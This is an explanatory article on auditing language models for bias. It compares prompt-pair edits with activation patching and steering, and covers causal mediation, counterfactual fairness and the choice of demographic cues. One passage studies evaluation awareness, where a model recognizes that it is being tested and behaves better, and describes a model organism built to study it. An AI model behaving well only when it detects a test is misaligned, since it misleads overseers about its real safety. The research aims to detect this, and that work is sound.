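# Prompt Rewriting versus Activation Intervention in Audits of Model Behavior

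## Two ways to ask whether a model uses an attribute

A large language model takes in text, called the prompt, and computes how probable each possible continuation is. Employers use such models to screen job applications, and researchers test them on medical decisions, so it matters whether the output depends on things it should not. In a counterfactual audit, an auditor changes one factor, holds the rest fixed as far as possible, and measures how the model's output changes. The auditor can make the change either by rewriting the prompt or by leaving the prompt alone and altering the numbers the model computes from it.

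Suppose a model screens résumés and an auditor wants to know whether an applicant's race affects the answer. The obvious test is to change the name. The economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan ran this test on employers in Boston and Chicago, and reported in 2004 that fictitious résumés with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes the same kind of experiment on fourteen language models. Each prompt tells the model to act as a hiring manager, gives it a real job posting and a candidate's profile, and asks for a one-word answer, "yes" or "no", on whether the candidate should get a phone screen. Two prompts form a prompt pair when their profiles have different names but the same education, employment history, age and gender. The name is the cue, the piece of text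 that signals the factor being tested.

Over 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, answered yes 2.12 percentage points more often for White names than for Black names. Every model from 2024 or later showed either no significant gap or a gap of up to 3.01 points in favor of Black names. So the name changes some answers, and the direction of the effect depends on the model. The counts do not show what about the name changes the answers.

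### What the model computes

The other test takes place inside the model and needs some vocabulary. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, explain, a model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Gemma 2B Instruct, a small model from Google, has 18 layers and vectors of 2,048 numbers. Each layer has an attention block, which brings in information from earlier positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its result to what is already there, so that the update at layer ℓ, much as *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) has it, is

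hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + (attention output) + (feed-forward output).

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel between layers. Whatever an early layer adds, including anything it computed from a name, stays available to later layers unless one of them removes it. An activation is the vector at a given layer and token position.

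After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. In the résumé case, only the logits for "yes" and "no" matter much. If the "yes" logit is 1.0 higher and all other tokens have negligible probability, the probability of "yes" is about 0.73. An edit that halves this gap lowers the probability to about 0.62. The applicant still gets the phone screen, so an auditor who counts only decisions would miss this sizeable change in probability.

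The last idea is a direction in the space of activations. Suppose an auditor collects a model's activations on many résumés and finds a line along which the résumés with Black names are separated from those with White names. A résumé's position on that line then measures the race its name suggests. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) reviews the evidence that models often encode high-level features as directions. It also reports exceptions, such as the days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

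A model can have a direction for an attribute but barely use it. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, studied Mistral-7B, an open model, as a simulator of survey respondents. Some of its attention heads (the parallel units that make up an attention block) arranged demographic groups much as the groups' real survey answers do, with a rank correlation of up to 0.63. But replacing the whole demographic identity in the prompt moved the model's predicted answers by less than 2% of their error.

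### The same résumé with the text untouched

An activation intervention replaces or edits an activation during a run and then lets the model finish. Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, did this with made-up university and job applications. A university profile gives the applicant's name, grade average, and number of extracurricular activities and strong recommendation letters, but never states race.

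Take two applicants, Connor and Lakesha. The auditor first runs the model on Lakesha's profile and saves the activation at a chosen layer and token. Then the auditor runs the model on Connor's profile and stops at the same place. Nguyen and Tan had already searched for a "race subspace", a set of directions that together carry the race suggested by the name. The auditor swaps only the part of the activation that lies in this subspace:

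new activation = (Connor's activation outside the subspace) + (Lakesha's activation inside it).

The model then completes its run. The text still has Connor's name and grades, and Lakesha's grades, which may be quite different, should not have been copied over. If the answer changes, something in the copied part affects the decision. Copying activations from one run into another is called patching. Steering is a simpler intervention that adds a multiple of a direction to the activations and needs no second applicant.

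Nguyen and Tan found that in 74 to 85% of test cases, their patch gave the same answer as actually changing the name. This is good evidence that they found a part of the activation through which names affect decisions. It is weaker evidence that this part encodes only race, because they trained the subspace to reproduce the effect of changing the name. If a name also suggests social class, the "race" subspace can encode class too. The subspace that worked best for reducing bias in Gemma had 500 of the 2,048 dimensions, which is easily large enough to encode class as well as race.

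### From the person to the answer

Both tests act on a causal chain:

person → cue in the text → internal representation → output.

A person's race influences the name their parents chose, and perhaps the college they attended and the associations they joined. Some of these details appear on the résumé as cues. The model's layers use the cues to compute a representation that may include race, and later layers may or may not use that representation to compute the logits. The influence of race can stop at any of these steps. For example, a name may not suggest a race, or the model may clearly represent the race a name suggests without its answers depending on it.

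The wording can also affect the output by a second path, which involves no inference about the person. Different names are different tokens, and these produce different vectors whatever the names imply about their bearers. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of emergency-room triage, illustrates the difficulty with a swap from "Keisha" to "Aaliyah", another Black female name. Race and gender stay the same, so neither can explain a change in the triage decision. A separate swap keeps Keisha's name and changes the 59-year-old patient from female to male.

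Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers about as often as changing the attribute does. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) gave 919 medical exam questions to DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. Changing the patient's gender changed the answer to 14.9% of the questions. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender changed the answer to 14.1%, and the difference was not statistically significant.

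Cues can also carry information about the person that is unrelated to the audited factor. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) removed the names from their résumés and added a line about a college alumni network. They used Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, to signal a Black applicant, and Georgetown and Emory to signal a White one. They matched the colleges by city and rough academic standing but concede that a college can still signal prestige, region or academic focus. An edit like this is a compound treatment because it changes the intended factor together with other features of the text.

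Changing the name in a prompt changes the cue, and the change influences the output through every path. An activation intervention keeps the wording constant and changes the internal representation, so it measures only the effect that passes through that representation (a mediated effect).

### Three kinds of factor

Race on a résumé is a protected attribute, a characteristic covered by discrimination law. In a medical example, *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) presented each clinical case under eight patient identities, combining four races and two sexes, and kept every other token the same. The case stated the patient's race and sex outright in one condition and only hinted at them through the patient's name in another.

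Auditors also study the identity of the user, rather than of someone described in the text. In an example from *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026), a user asks how to reverse a linked list and adds, "For reference, I'm a woman, and I'm a developer." The auditor changes "woman" to "man" and compares either the reading level of the two answers or the two activations along a direction for the user's expertise. Fuentes and Mueller report that race and gender shifted the internal measure in models whose answers hardly changed in reading level, but in the caption to their main chart they report no significant differences by gender or race.

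Prompts also commonly state the attribute outright. Those in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) say "I am" followed by one of 18 identities, which cover education, religion, race, career, age and gender. Dependence on such a cue is not always a fault, since a child who asks a medical question should probably get a different answer than an adult would.

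The remaining factor is whether the model is being tested or serving real users. A model may recognize that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions this. This is called evaluation awareness, and if it improves the model's behavior, a safety test will make the model look safer than it is. A typical prompt pair, from *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), is "You are talking to a real user" and "You are talking to an AI evaluator".

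In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) applied both methods to this factor in a single model. They had trained the open model Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognized an evaluation. On a benchmark of harmful requests, the symbol appeared in 5.0% of responses. Telling the model in its standing instructions that the interaction was an evaluation raised the rate to 94.3%, while steering its activations toward "evaluation" instead raised it to 40.8%.

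Steering had less than half the effect of the sentence, but this doesn't mean that the sentence revealed the true effect. Researchers can adjust the strength of steering, while a sentence has no equivalent setting. Donnelly and colleagues tuned their steering on separate prompts to be as effective as possible without harming the model's performance. The sentence also does more than shift a representation of being tested, because it is an explicit statement placed where the model normally receives its instructions.

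### The case for each method

Editing prompts produces realistic inputs, since real applicants have names and a deployed model could receive the edited résumé. The method also needs no access to the model's internals, so Gao and colleagues could compare systems from eight companies, including some that keep their models' weights private. And it measures the effect on the applicant. Someone whom a screening model rejects under one name but would have accepted under another has a complaint, regardless of how the name influenced the model.

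That defense works for claims about names but not for claims about race. Yang and colleagues point out that "the effect of gender" has no single value because an auditor can express gender through pronouns, a stated label or a name, and each may produce a different result. They still found a clear gender bias when they compared gender swaps with paraphrases in a task of guessing people's occupations from short biographies, and they do not conclude that prompt audits are worthless.

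Prompts also vary in how realistic they are. Karvonen and Marks found little bias in several models when they gave them bare résumés and an instruction not to discriminate. They then added details a real employer would supply, such as a company's name and a description of its culture, or a demand to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these details, the models favored Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12%.

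Those who prefer activation interventions can reply that their method targets the factor itself. The text stays the same, so wording cannot explain a change in the answer. The college experiment is their best example. Karvonen and Marks computed a race direction from a separate set of synthetic prompts that contained no résumés, and neutralized it inside the model. The gap between the historically Black colleges and the others shrank to a low level. If the gap had been due only to prestige or region, neutralizing the race direction should have changed it little, unless that direction also carries prestige and region. That possibility is hard to rule out, but it is a narrower doubt than the college cue raises on its own.

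The more serious objection is that the edited model may no longer be the one people use. A patched activation joins part of one applicant's vector to the rest of another's, and perhaps no résumé would produce that combination. Such an activation is called off-manifold because it lies outside the range that the model produces on ordinary inputs. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, examined three popular kinds of intervention and found that all three pushed activations away from their natural distribution. This is often harmless because later layers are insensitive to the difference. But they also constructed cases in which the off-manifold activation triggered a computation that ordinary inputs do not. The output in these cases matched the researcher's hypothesis, so an auditor who looked only at the output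 would think the hypothesis was confirmed.

Steering raises the same worry in a simpler form. Fuentes and Mueller steered Meta's Llama-3-8B away from "expertise" while it judged candidates for an IT job, and its hiring rate fell from 95.3% to 41.2%. The drop shows that the decision responds to that direction, but steering can't show whether changing the name on a résumé would ever move the activation that far along it.

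## Choosing which kind of dependence to measure

Two auditors can report different values for the "effect of race" on the same hiring model and both be right, if one swapped the applicant's name and the other patched an activation. Statisticians met the same problem in medicine, where a drug can act on a disease directly and also through something it leads the patient to do. Their definitions of these effects apply to language models almost unchanged.

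### Total, mediated and direct effects

Let x be the original prompt and x′ the edited one. Z is the internal representation the auditor has chosen to study, such as the part of an activation that lies in a race subspace. Y is the output, here the probability of an interview. Write Y(x, Z from x′) for the output when the model reads x while the auditor overwrites Z with the value it takes on x′. Then:

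total effect = Y(x′) − Y(x)

mediated effect = Y(x, Z from x′) − Y(x)

direct effect = Y(x′, Z from x) − Y(x)

A prompt pair measures the total effect. Patching the new text's value of Z into the original run measures the mediated effect. To measure the direct effect, the auditor runs the new text with Z held at its original value, which leaves only the influence that bypasses Z. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first appeared in 2001) calls the mediated and direct effects "natural." *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces the direct effect to earlier work by Robins and Greenland in 1992.

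In an invented example, an auditor runs a hiring model on many applications, with a White name in x and a Black name in x′, and records the average interview rate in all four combinations.

| | Z from x | Z from x′ |
|---|---|---|
| Text x | 0.50 | 0.47 |
| Text x′ | 0.44 | 0.42 |

The total effect is 0.42 − 0.50 = −0.08. The mediated effect is 0.47 − 0.50 = −0.03, and the direct effect is 0.44 − 0.50 = −0.06. The mediated and direct effects add up to −0.09, which is 0.01 larger in magnitude than the total effect.

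The direct and mediated effects don't add up to the total effect because the text and the representation interact, so the effect of changing one depends on the state of the other. The applicant loses three points from patching the representation when the text is x, but only two when the text is x′ (from 0.44 to 0.42). Pearl proves an exact identity, in which the total effect equals the mediated effect minus the direct effect of the reverse change. The reverse change starts from x′ and restores the old text while Z stays as it was, which gives 0.47 − 0.42 = +0.05, and −0.03 − 0.05 = −0.08. In a linear system, the reverse change would have exactly the opposite effect, so the direct and mediated effects would add up to the total. A language model is not linear, and its final softmax alone would be enough to break that equality. An auditor can therefore defend either 38% (three points of eight)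 or 25% (two of eight) as the share of the gap that runs through Z, and should say which text the figure assumes.

The discrepancy can be much larger. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. If aspirin alone does nothing, the direct effect (treatment without aspirin) and the mediated effect (aspirin without treatment) are both zero, yet the treatment cures the patient. So a mediated effect of zero does not prove that a representation is irrelevant.

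Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) brought this analysis to language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. They studied gender bias in GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. For prompts such as "The nurse said that", they divided the probability of "he" as the next word by the probability of "she". For this prompt the ratio was 3.1% to 22.4%, or about 0.14. Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised it to about 13.1. They then kept "nurse" in the text but set selected neurons (single entries of the activation) to the values those neurons have when the word is "man".

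Their results show how much the measured effect depends on the choice of Z. In the small version of GPT-2, the mediated effects of individual neurons summed to 4.0, measured as proportional change in the ratio, while changing all the neurons at once gave 112.3. The second figure equals the total effect by definition, because no path bypasses Z once it includes every neuron. If Z is too narrow, any part of the model's representation of gender that it misses counts as "direct". Because "direct" means only "not through this Z", a direct effect of −0.06 in the hiring example could still be an effect of race. When Vig and colleagues used attention heads as the mediator, the direct and mediated effects nearly added up to the total. They call this surprising and show that it requires the absence of the kind of interaction in the table above.

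An auditor can run a model on the same prompt as often as needed, and so can observe all four cells of the table. A doctor cannot do the equivalent with a patient, because measuring a natural direct effect would require observing the same person both treated and untreated. The auditor still has the difficult task of deciding which of the numbers is relevant to fairness.

### A world in which the applicant had another race

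An influential proposal starts from the person instead of the prompt. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a decision fair to someone if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Let A be the protected attribute, W the person's other observed attributes and Ŷ the decision. For someone with A = a and W = w, the definition requires

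P(Ŷ with A set to a = y | W = w, A = a) = P(Ŷ with A set to a′ = y | W = w, A = a)

for every possible decision y and every other group a′. The calculation has three steps. The analyst infers the person's unobserved background traits from the observed data, sets A to its new value, and recomputes everything that A influences.

That last step makes the test very different from swapping a name in a prompt, which keeps the applicant's college and work history fixed. Counterfactual fairness lets them change if race influenced them. A model could give identical answers to every pair of names and still fail the test because it rewards a college that the applicant would have been more likely to attend as a member of another group.

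Kusner and colleagues illustrate the definition with car insurance. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also like red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars too, but drive no worse than anyone else. With U for aggressiveness, suppose

red car = αA + βU, and accidents = γU.

An insurer that sets prices by car color alone overcharges the group without using race. If it instead fits a linear regression on both color and race, its prediction is (γ/β) × red car − (αγ/β) × A, which simplifies to γU, with no race term. So deleting race from the data can introduce unfairness, and here the fair price needs race as an input.

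This conclusion holds only if the causal graph is right. If red cars themselves caused accidents, the same regression would no longer be counterfactually fair. Researchers cannot fully determine the correct graph from data, since infinitely many sets of equations fit the same observations, even experimental ones. Kusner and colleagues accept this and describe such models as provisional conjectures. When they predicted first-year law school grades, they judged that race and sex affect every score available to them, so they had to postulate an unobserved quantity, "knowledge", and predict from that.

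The definition also rules out every path from race to the decision, including paths through real qualifications. Many people would find that too strict for hiring, and Kusner and colleagues offer a version that rules out only the paths the analyst lists as unfair. Their examples show that the analyst can't tell which paths are unfair from the shape of the graph alone. In the 1970s, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of male and 35% of female applicants to graduate school. The gap vanished within departments, because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Kusner and colleagues regard the path from sex through department to admission as acceptable if applicants chose their departments freely. In another example, a bank predicts loan defaults. Race affects employment, because some employers are prejudiced, and employment affects default. Here they would forbid the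 bank to rely on the default risk itself.

In both examples, the attribute influences a relevant fact, which influences the outcome. The verdicts differ because of a judgment about who is responsible for that fact. The applicant chose the department, but the borrower lost a job because of someone else's prejudice. Many qualifications, such as grades from an underfunded school, fall between these two cases. An auditor who builds prompt pairs with identical qualifications has already decided to treat the attribute's influence through qualifications as acceptable, and it would be better to state that decision.

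Lawyers and interpretability researchers can easily misunderstand each other because they use "direct" for different paths. Pearl quotes a 1996 US appeals court ruling that the central question is whether the employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of another race "and everything else had been the same". There the mediator is the applicant's qualifications and the direct effect of race is the objectionable one, whereas in an activation audit the mediator is the model's representation of race and the mediated effect looks most like discrimination.

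### Can anyone change race and nothing else?

The court's phrase assumes that "everything else" can stay the same. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, rejects that assumption, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?*, develop the objection in detail. Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, set it out as an argument, roughly as follows:

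1. A person suffers direct racial discrimination only if her race causes her worse treatment.
2. Race can be a cause in a causal model only if one can intervene on it separately from the model's other variables. (This requirement is called modularity. Race may still affect those variables, but changing race must be a distinct act from changing them.)
3. Race is a social construction, and names, schools and jobs are part of what constitutes it. Intervening on race therefore already means intervening on them.
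4. So causal models cannot represent racial discrimination.

Most of the dispute is over step 3. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann defend it with an analogy to religion. Suppose someone draws a causal graph with an arrow from "Catholic" to "attends Sunday Mass" and another to "believes the Pope is infallible". One Catholic might stay home on Sundays, but if no Catholic attended Mass or recognized the Pope, the word would no longer refer to the same religion. The arrows wrongly present parts of Catholicism as its effects. They say the same of sex and the choice of department at Berkeley, because the expectation that men rather than women will study mathematics is part of what it means, socially, to be a man or a woman.

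They also imagine an admissions officer who turns away people with attached earlobes. The officer is irrational and unkind, but this isn't discrimination of the kind that worries us about race, because nothing else in society depends on earlobes. Someone who strips away everything associated with race to isolate its pure effect risks being left with a trait as socially insignificant as earlobes. Kohler-Hausmann concludes that discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", one that both describes and evaluates. To detect it, a researcher needs an account of what the racial categories consist of and a moral theory of how to treat people given those categories.

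In 2016 Sen and Wasow accepted that race is a bundle of elements but proposed a more practical test, which manipulates the elements and counts it as racial discrimination if any of them causes worse treatment. This suits an auditor, who can edit elements such as a name or a neighborhood one at a time. But the test is too broad, because if the college someone attended is one element of race, a model that rates graduates of stronger colleges higher discriminates by definition.

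Mossé and colleagues instead reject the assumption, shared by both camps, that race and its constituents belong in a single causal model. They use the example of a bird trained to peck at red things. Changing an object from crimson to cyan also changes it from red to blue, and nobody demands that we change red while holding crimson fixed, because red is just a coarser description. Race, they argue, is likewise a coarse description of many lower-level facts about a person, and changing it means changing enough of those facts. This answers the objection in principle, but it works only if the different ways of making the change have nearly the same effect, as changing crimson to cyan and scarlet to turquoise do for the bird.

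For language models, that condition often seems to fail. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of signaling a user's race to three models asked for medical, salary and legal advice. The cues were names, dialect, earlier conversation and outright statement, and each was scored by how the answers shifted from those to the same prompt with no cue. The shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the cue type was the same, but the shifts for a single race correlated at only about 0.66 across cue types. In legal advice from GPT-5.2, some cues favored Black users and others favored White users. So race, like gender in the argument of Yang and colleagues, has no single effect for an audit to find, though the effects of names, dialect and stated identity are each well defined.

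### Perceived race, and the model's version of it

In 2011, Greiner and Rubin proposed manipulating perceived race rather than race itself. An employer reacts to the race he believes an applicant to be, and an experimenter can change that belief without changing anyone's race. Researchers do this when they send out résumés with different names. The approach seems even better suited to language models, which receive only cues about the applicant.

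Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, answer that the difficulty arises again within the perception of race. They cite experiments in which Black names prompted beliefs about social class and criminal records, and one in which people more readily saw a shove as violent when the person shoving was Black. If beliefs about class are part of perceiving race, a study of prosecutors that adjusts for the defendant's class removes part of the effect under study. Researchers often make the adjustment anyway, because they think the wrong is treating equally poor defendants differently. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to such moral judgments only when researchers present them as statistics.

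An activation intervention might seem to avoid this problem, because an auditor can set something like a model's perception of race to a chosen value, which nobody can do to a prosecutor. The intervention is also exact and repeatable, because the auditor specifies the layer, the token position, the set of directions and the values to write there. For any Z the auditor picks, the mediated effect is a definite number.

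The number does not justify calling Z "race". The auditor finds Z by comparing examples labeled Black with examples labeled White, and someone had to choose those labels. *Racial categories in machine learning* (2018) criticizes the fairness literature for paying comparatively little attention to how protected labels come about. Here the labels determine the result. Like Nguyen and Tan's subspace, the direction can capture class along with race. If the auditor balances the examples by neighborhood to prevent this, the direction may leave out a stereotype about class that the model attaches to race and acts on. This is the prosecutor problem again, but here it arises in choosing examples rather than controls.

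So an internal representation is easier to define precisely as a target for manipulation, but whether it represents race is no clearer. Using one does make some of the disagreement testable. An auditor can find one direction from names and another from dialect, then check whether patching either direction reproduces the effect of the other cue. Tonneau and colleagues found weak agreement between cues, so there is no reason to assume that it will.

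### Matching the estimate to the complaint

A claim of disparate treatment is a claim that the employer treated someone worse because of race. Mossé and colleagues quote a 2020 Supreme Court decision on Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, that describes the "but-for" test as changing one thing at a time and seeing whether the outcome changes. The closest estimate of this is the total effect of a prompt edit that leaves the stated qualifications alone. For an individual complainant, the change in her own case is what matters, because Kusner and colleagues warn that an average of zero can hide strong discrimination against half the people and in favor of the other half. Title VII also makes it unlawful for race to be a "motivating factor" when other factors contributed. Under that standard, a shift in probability that reverses no decision might matter, but only as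 evidence. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny that the law defines disparate treatment as the causal effect of perceived race.

Disparate impact concerns how a practice affects groups, even if it takes no account of race. The basic estimate is the difference in selection rates,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0),

and it requires no counterfactual at all. It does require the real applicant pool. Imagine a model that ignores names completely and interviews everyone except people with a year's gap in employment. If 30% of one group and 15% of another have such a gap, the interview rates are 70% and 85%. The total effect of changing the name is zero, and so is the effect mediated by any representation of race. No number of prompt pairs that vary only the name would reveal the difference.

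An auditor needs the mediated effect, not just the total effect, to support a mechanistic claim such as "the model rejects these applicants because it represents them as Black". In the worked example, the mediated effect is two or three of the eight points, depending on the text. The auditor still needs the total effect to tell an applicant how much her name hurt her chances.

A developer who plans to fix the model by neutralizing the race direction needs to know the gap that will remain afterward. Pearl calls this a controlled direct effect, the difference between the two prompts when Z is held at the same chosen value in both. With Z held at its value from x, the remaining gap in the example is 0.44 − 0.50 = −0.06, and with Z from x′ it is 0.42 − 0.47 = −0.05. A neutral value could leave a different gap, so the developer has to run the model with the value that the fix will use.

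The philosophical problem with race mostly disappears when the factor is whether a model is being tested, because a developer can give the same model the same task in a test and in deployment. An auditor who wants to know whether test results will hold up in use needs to measure the total effect of that change in setting, including every difference a real deployment brings. Showing that the model behaves well because it recognizes the test requires measuring the part of the effect mediated by that recognition, and the auditor must first find where the model represents that it is being tested.

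## Writing the prompt pairs, and what else changes with the attribute

To measure a total effect, an auditor needs prompt pairs and must choose how the text will convey the attribute. In one of the prompts that Tonneau and colleagues used, a user writes "I have had unexplained weight loss for two days" and asks whether to see a doctor. There are at least six ways to signal that this user is Black. The user can say so, or the auditor can state it in a memory line, like the notes a chatbot keeps about someone between conversations. The auditor can also give the user a name such as Tyrone, rewrite the request in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), put a Black user's earlier conversation before it, or add a cultural detail that hints at the user's background. Each method also changes something besides race.

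### Labels, memory lines and cultural details

An explicit label changes few words and leaves no doubt about which group the auditor means. But people seldom state their race before asking about weight loss, so the statement itself may affect the answer. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) signaled a user's gender, race or age to seven models in six ways, and tested whether answers differed significantly between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute. They differed in 20 combinations when the user's message stated the attribute, but in only one when the system prompt gave just a name. Weeber and colleagues suggest that a model may treat the user's statement as a request for a personalized answer. If so, an audit that uses labels measures the combined effect of race and of a hint that race is relevant.

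A memory line weakens that hint, because the user didn't choose to bring the subject up. It still signals that somebody thought the fact worth storing. It also comes before the user's message, and Weeber and colleagues found that cues in the message had more effect than cues in the standing instructions. Two auditors can therefore get different results from the same label if they put it in different places.

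Labels can also make a model more careful. *ImplicitBBQ* (Vedula, Anghan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with questions about two people. In one, two people talk in a park and the model has to say which one has trouble remembering things. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the correct response is "unknown". One version labels them as an old man and a younger one, while the other gives Person A wrinkles and Person B smooth skin. Across such questions, eight open-weight models averaged 87% correct with labels and 27% with cultural or physical details. Their bias score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero when answers don't lean toward the stereotype, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. With details unrelated to any group, such as owning a blue pen, each model was at least 93% correct, so an extra sentence about each person was not enough to cause the errors.

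Vedula and colleagues conclude that models have learned to suppress stereotypes when they see a label. Their results on geographic region support this. When a label gave the region, some models avoided the stereotyped person even when the text made the right answer clear, and Mistral-7B's bias score was −0.64. When details replaced the labels, the region scores stayed between 0.01 and 0.07.

Cultural details pose a separate problem because they are facts about the person and may be relevant to the question. Vedula and colleagues threw out questions that a cue could answer by itself, such as who walks faster when the cue for old age involves walking. Some of the remaining cues are hard to interpret. A burka suggests both a religion and a gender. Their example of a cue for poverty is being homeless, which is a form of poverty rather than a hint of it. They had no cues for race because their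 annotators didn't agree well enough on any of the candidates.

Labels, the most obvious cue, don't always give an upper limit on bias. Labels produced the most group differences in the advice that Weeber and colleagues studied, but far less bias than details did in *ImplicitBBQ*.

### Names, and the objection they were meant to answer

The use of names comes from experiments on employers. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 résumés in response to over 1,300 newspaper advertisements, building on earlier, mostly British, tests by mail. They wanted to avoid an objection to studies that sent Black and White actors to job interviews. By their account, James Heckman and Peter Siegelman pointed out that such a study works only if the two actors are identical in everything an employer might care about except race. Researchers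 matched the actors on height, weight, dialect and hairstyle and trained them for days, but could not remove every difference. The actors also knew the purpose of the study, which might have changed how they acted.

Résumés avoid both problems. Bertrand and Mullainathan randomly assigned White-sounding or Black-sounding names to the same résumés, so the names must have caused the difference in callbacks (9.65% for White names and 6.45% for Black names). Unlike an employer, a model can read each version with no memory of the other, so a prompt pair gives an even cleaner comparison.

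Randomization shows that the name caused the gap but not which of the name's associations did. Bertrand and Mullainathan wrote that, strictly speaking, they had measured the effect of how racially distinctive a name sounds. They had considered signaling race through membership of a minority organization, but feared that it would convey even more besides race. They also tested each name on 30 people in public places in Chicago and dropped a few, including Maurice and Jerome, that were distinctively Black in birth records but that many people did not recognize as such.

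Few later researchers tested how people perceive the names they used. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found 89 studies of this type and reports that only 17.5% did so. More than a third reused names from Bertrand and Mullainathan or from one other published list. Gaddis then surveyed 7,881 people online, asking which race they associated with names from New York birth records. Respondents identified the Black names as Black 75% of the time when no surname was given, 82.5% with a typically Black surname, and 66.5% with a typically White one.

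The class of the families who use a name made a larger difference. DaQuan and Jabari are almost equally distinctive, since about 92% of the New York children with either name had Black mothers. But 12.8% of the mothers who chose DaQuan had attended college, compared with 56.8% of those who chose Jabari. Respondents read 91.8% of Black names as Black in the quarter of names with the least educated mothers, and 59.5% in the quarter with the most educated.

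An auditor who wants a clearer signal of race would naturally pick the names whose race people recognize best, but those tend to come from less educated families, so they are more likely to signal class too. Bertrand and Mullainathan looked for an effect of class and found little. A name's callback rate had little relation to the education of the mothers who used it, and a better address helped Black applicants no more than White ones. That is reasonable evidence about employers in 2001 and 2002, but it doesn't carry over to language models. Crabtree et al. (2022) also note that few studies have examined what names signal besides race. An auditor can test a particular model for an effect of class by swapping DaQuan for Jabari, much as *EQUITRIAGE* swapped Keisha for Aaliyah.

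### Dialect and earlier conversations

To vary dialect, Tonneau and colleagues had a small OpenAI model translate their prompts into AAVE. A native speaker checked all 546 separately translated pieces and corrected two. The translation kept every number and hardly changed the length. But it changed the grammar (the user "done had" unexplained weight loss), the formality, some of the spelling ("bruizin'" for "bruising"), and a few place names ("Chi-Town" for "Chicago"). AAVE can also suggest where a person comes from, and many Black Americans don't speak it.

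AAVE also has no good White counterpart. Tonneau and colleagues compared it with the original prompts in standard English, which don't mark the user as White the way a name or label would. Using a White regional dialect instead would have introduced differences in region or class. So the dialect test compares a marked prompt with an unmarked one, unlike the name test, where both prompts are marked.

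Using an earlier conversation to signal the attribute changes even more. Tonneau and colleagues used real exchanges between chatbots and people who had reported their race. Heckman's objection applies again here, because two people's conversations differ in as many ways as two actors do. In one of their two collections, they could match conversations that began with the same request. In the other, they matched the number of turns and the general structure, but not the topic.

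The topic of a conversation matters a great deal. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) added requests for advice to the end of tens of thousands of real conversations. Where the average recommended salary differed significantly between demographic groups, the gap was never more than $571, but recommendations could differ by $20,000 between individual conversations. On one collection of conversations, a regression explained 78% of the variation in the salaries that Meta's Llama-3.1 8B recommended, and topics were the strongest predictors. Users who had talked about luxury travel got higher figures, while those who had talked about budget travel or looking for a job got lower ones.

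Younger users discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why they got slightly lower salaries. This effect could arise without the model representing their age. But adding topic to the regressions reduced the influence of the demographic variables by only about 14%, so topic explains only part of the gap. Whether to hold topic constant depends on the complaint being investigated, as it does with qualifications in hiring. An auditor who wants to measure the effect of perceived age needs to match topics, but doing so would hide a gap that young users experience.

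### The same attribute under four cues

Tonneau and colleagues ran the most thorough comparison of cues. They expanded 501 requests for healthcare, salary and legal advice into 14,440 base prompts by varying details such as symptoms, jobs and cities. The answers to these prompts should not depend on race or gender. Adding dialect, earlier conversations, and memory lines with names or labels produced 14.8 million prompts, which they gave to Llama-3.1 8B, the fully open model OLMo-2 7B, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

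The correlation of about 0.66 between the shifts from different cue types in this experiment is an average over pairs of cues that varied widely. Shifts from names and labels agreed fairly well, at about 0.84, though some of that may come from their shared format. Shifts from earlier conversations correlated with those from the other cues at about 0.7, and shifts from dialect at only about 0.49. Shifts from three lists of names with little overlap correlated with one another at about 0.99, so an auditor who replaces one list of names with another learns almost nothing about whether the result holds for other cues.

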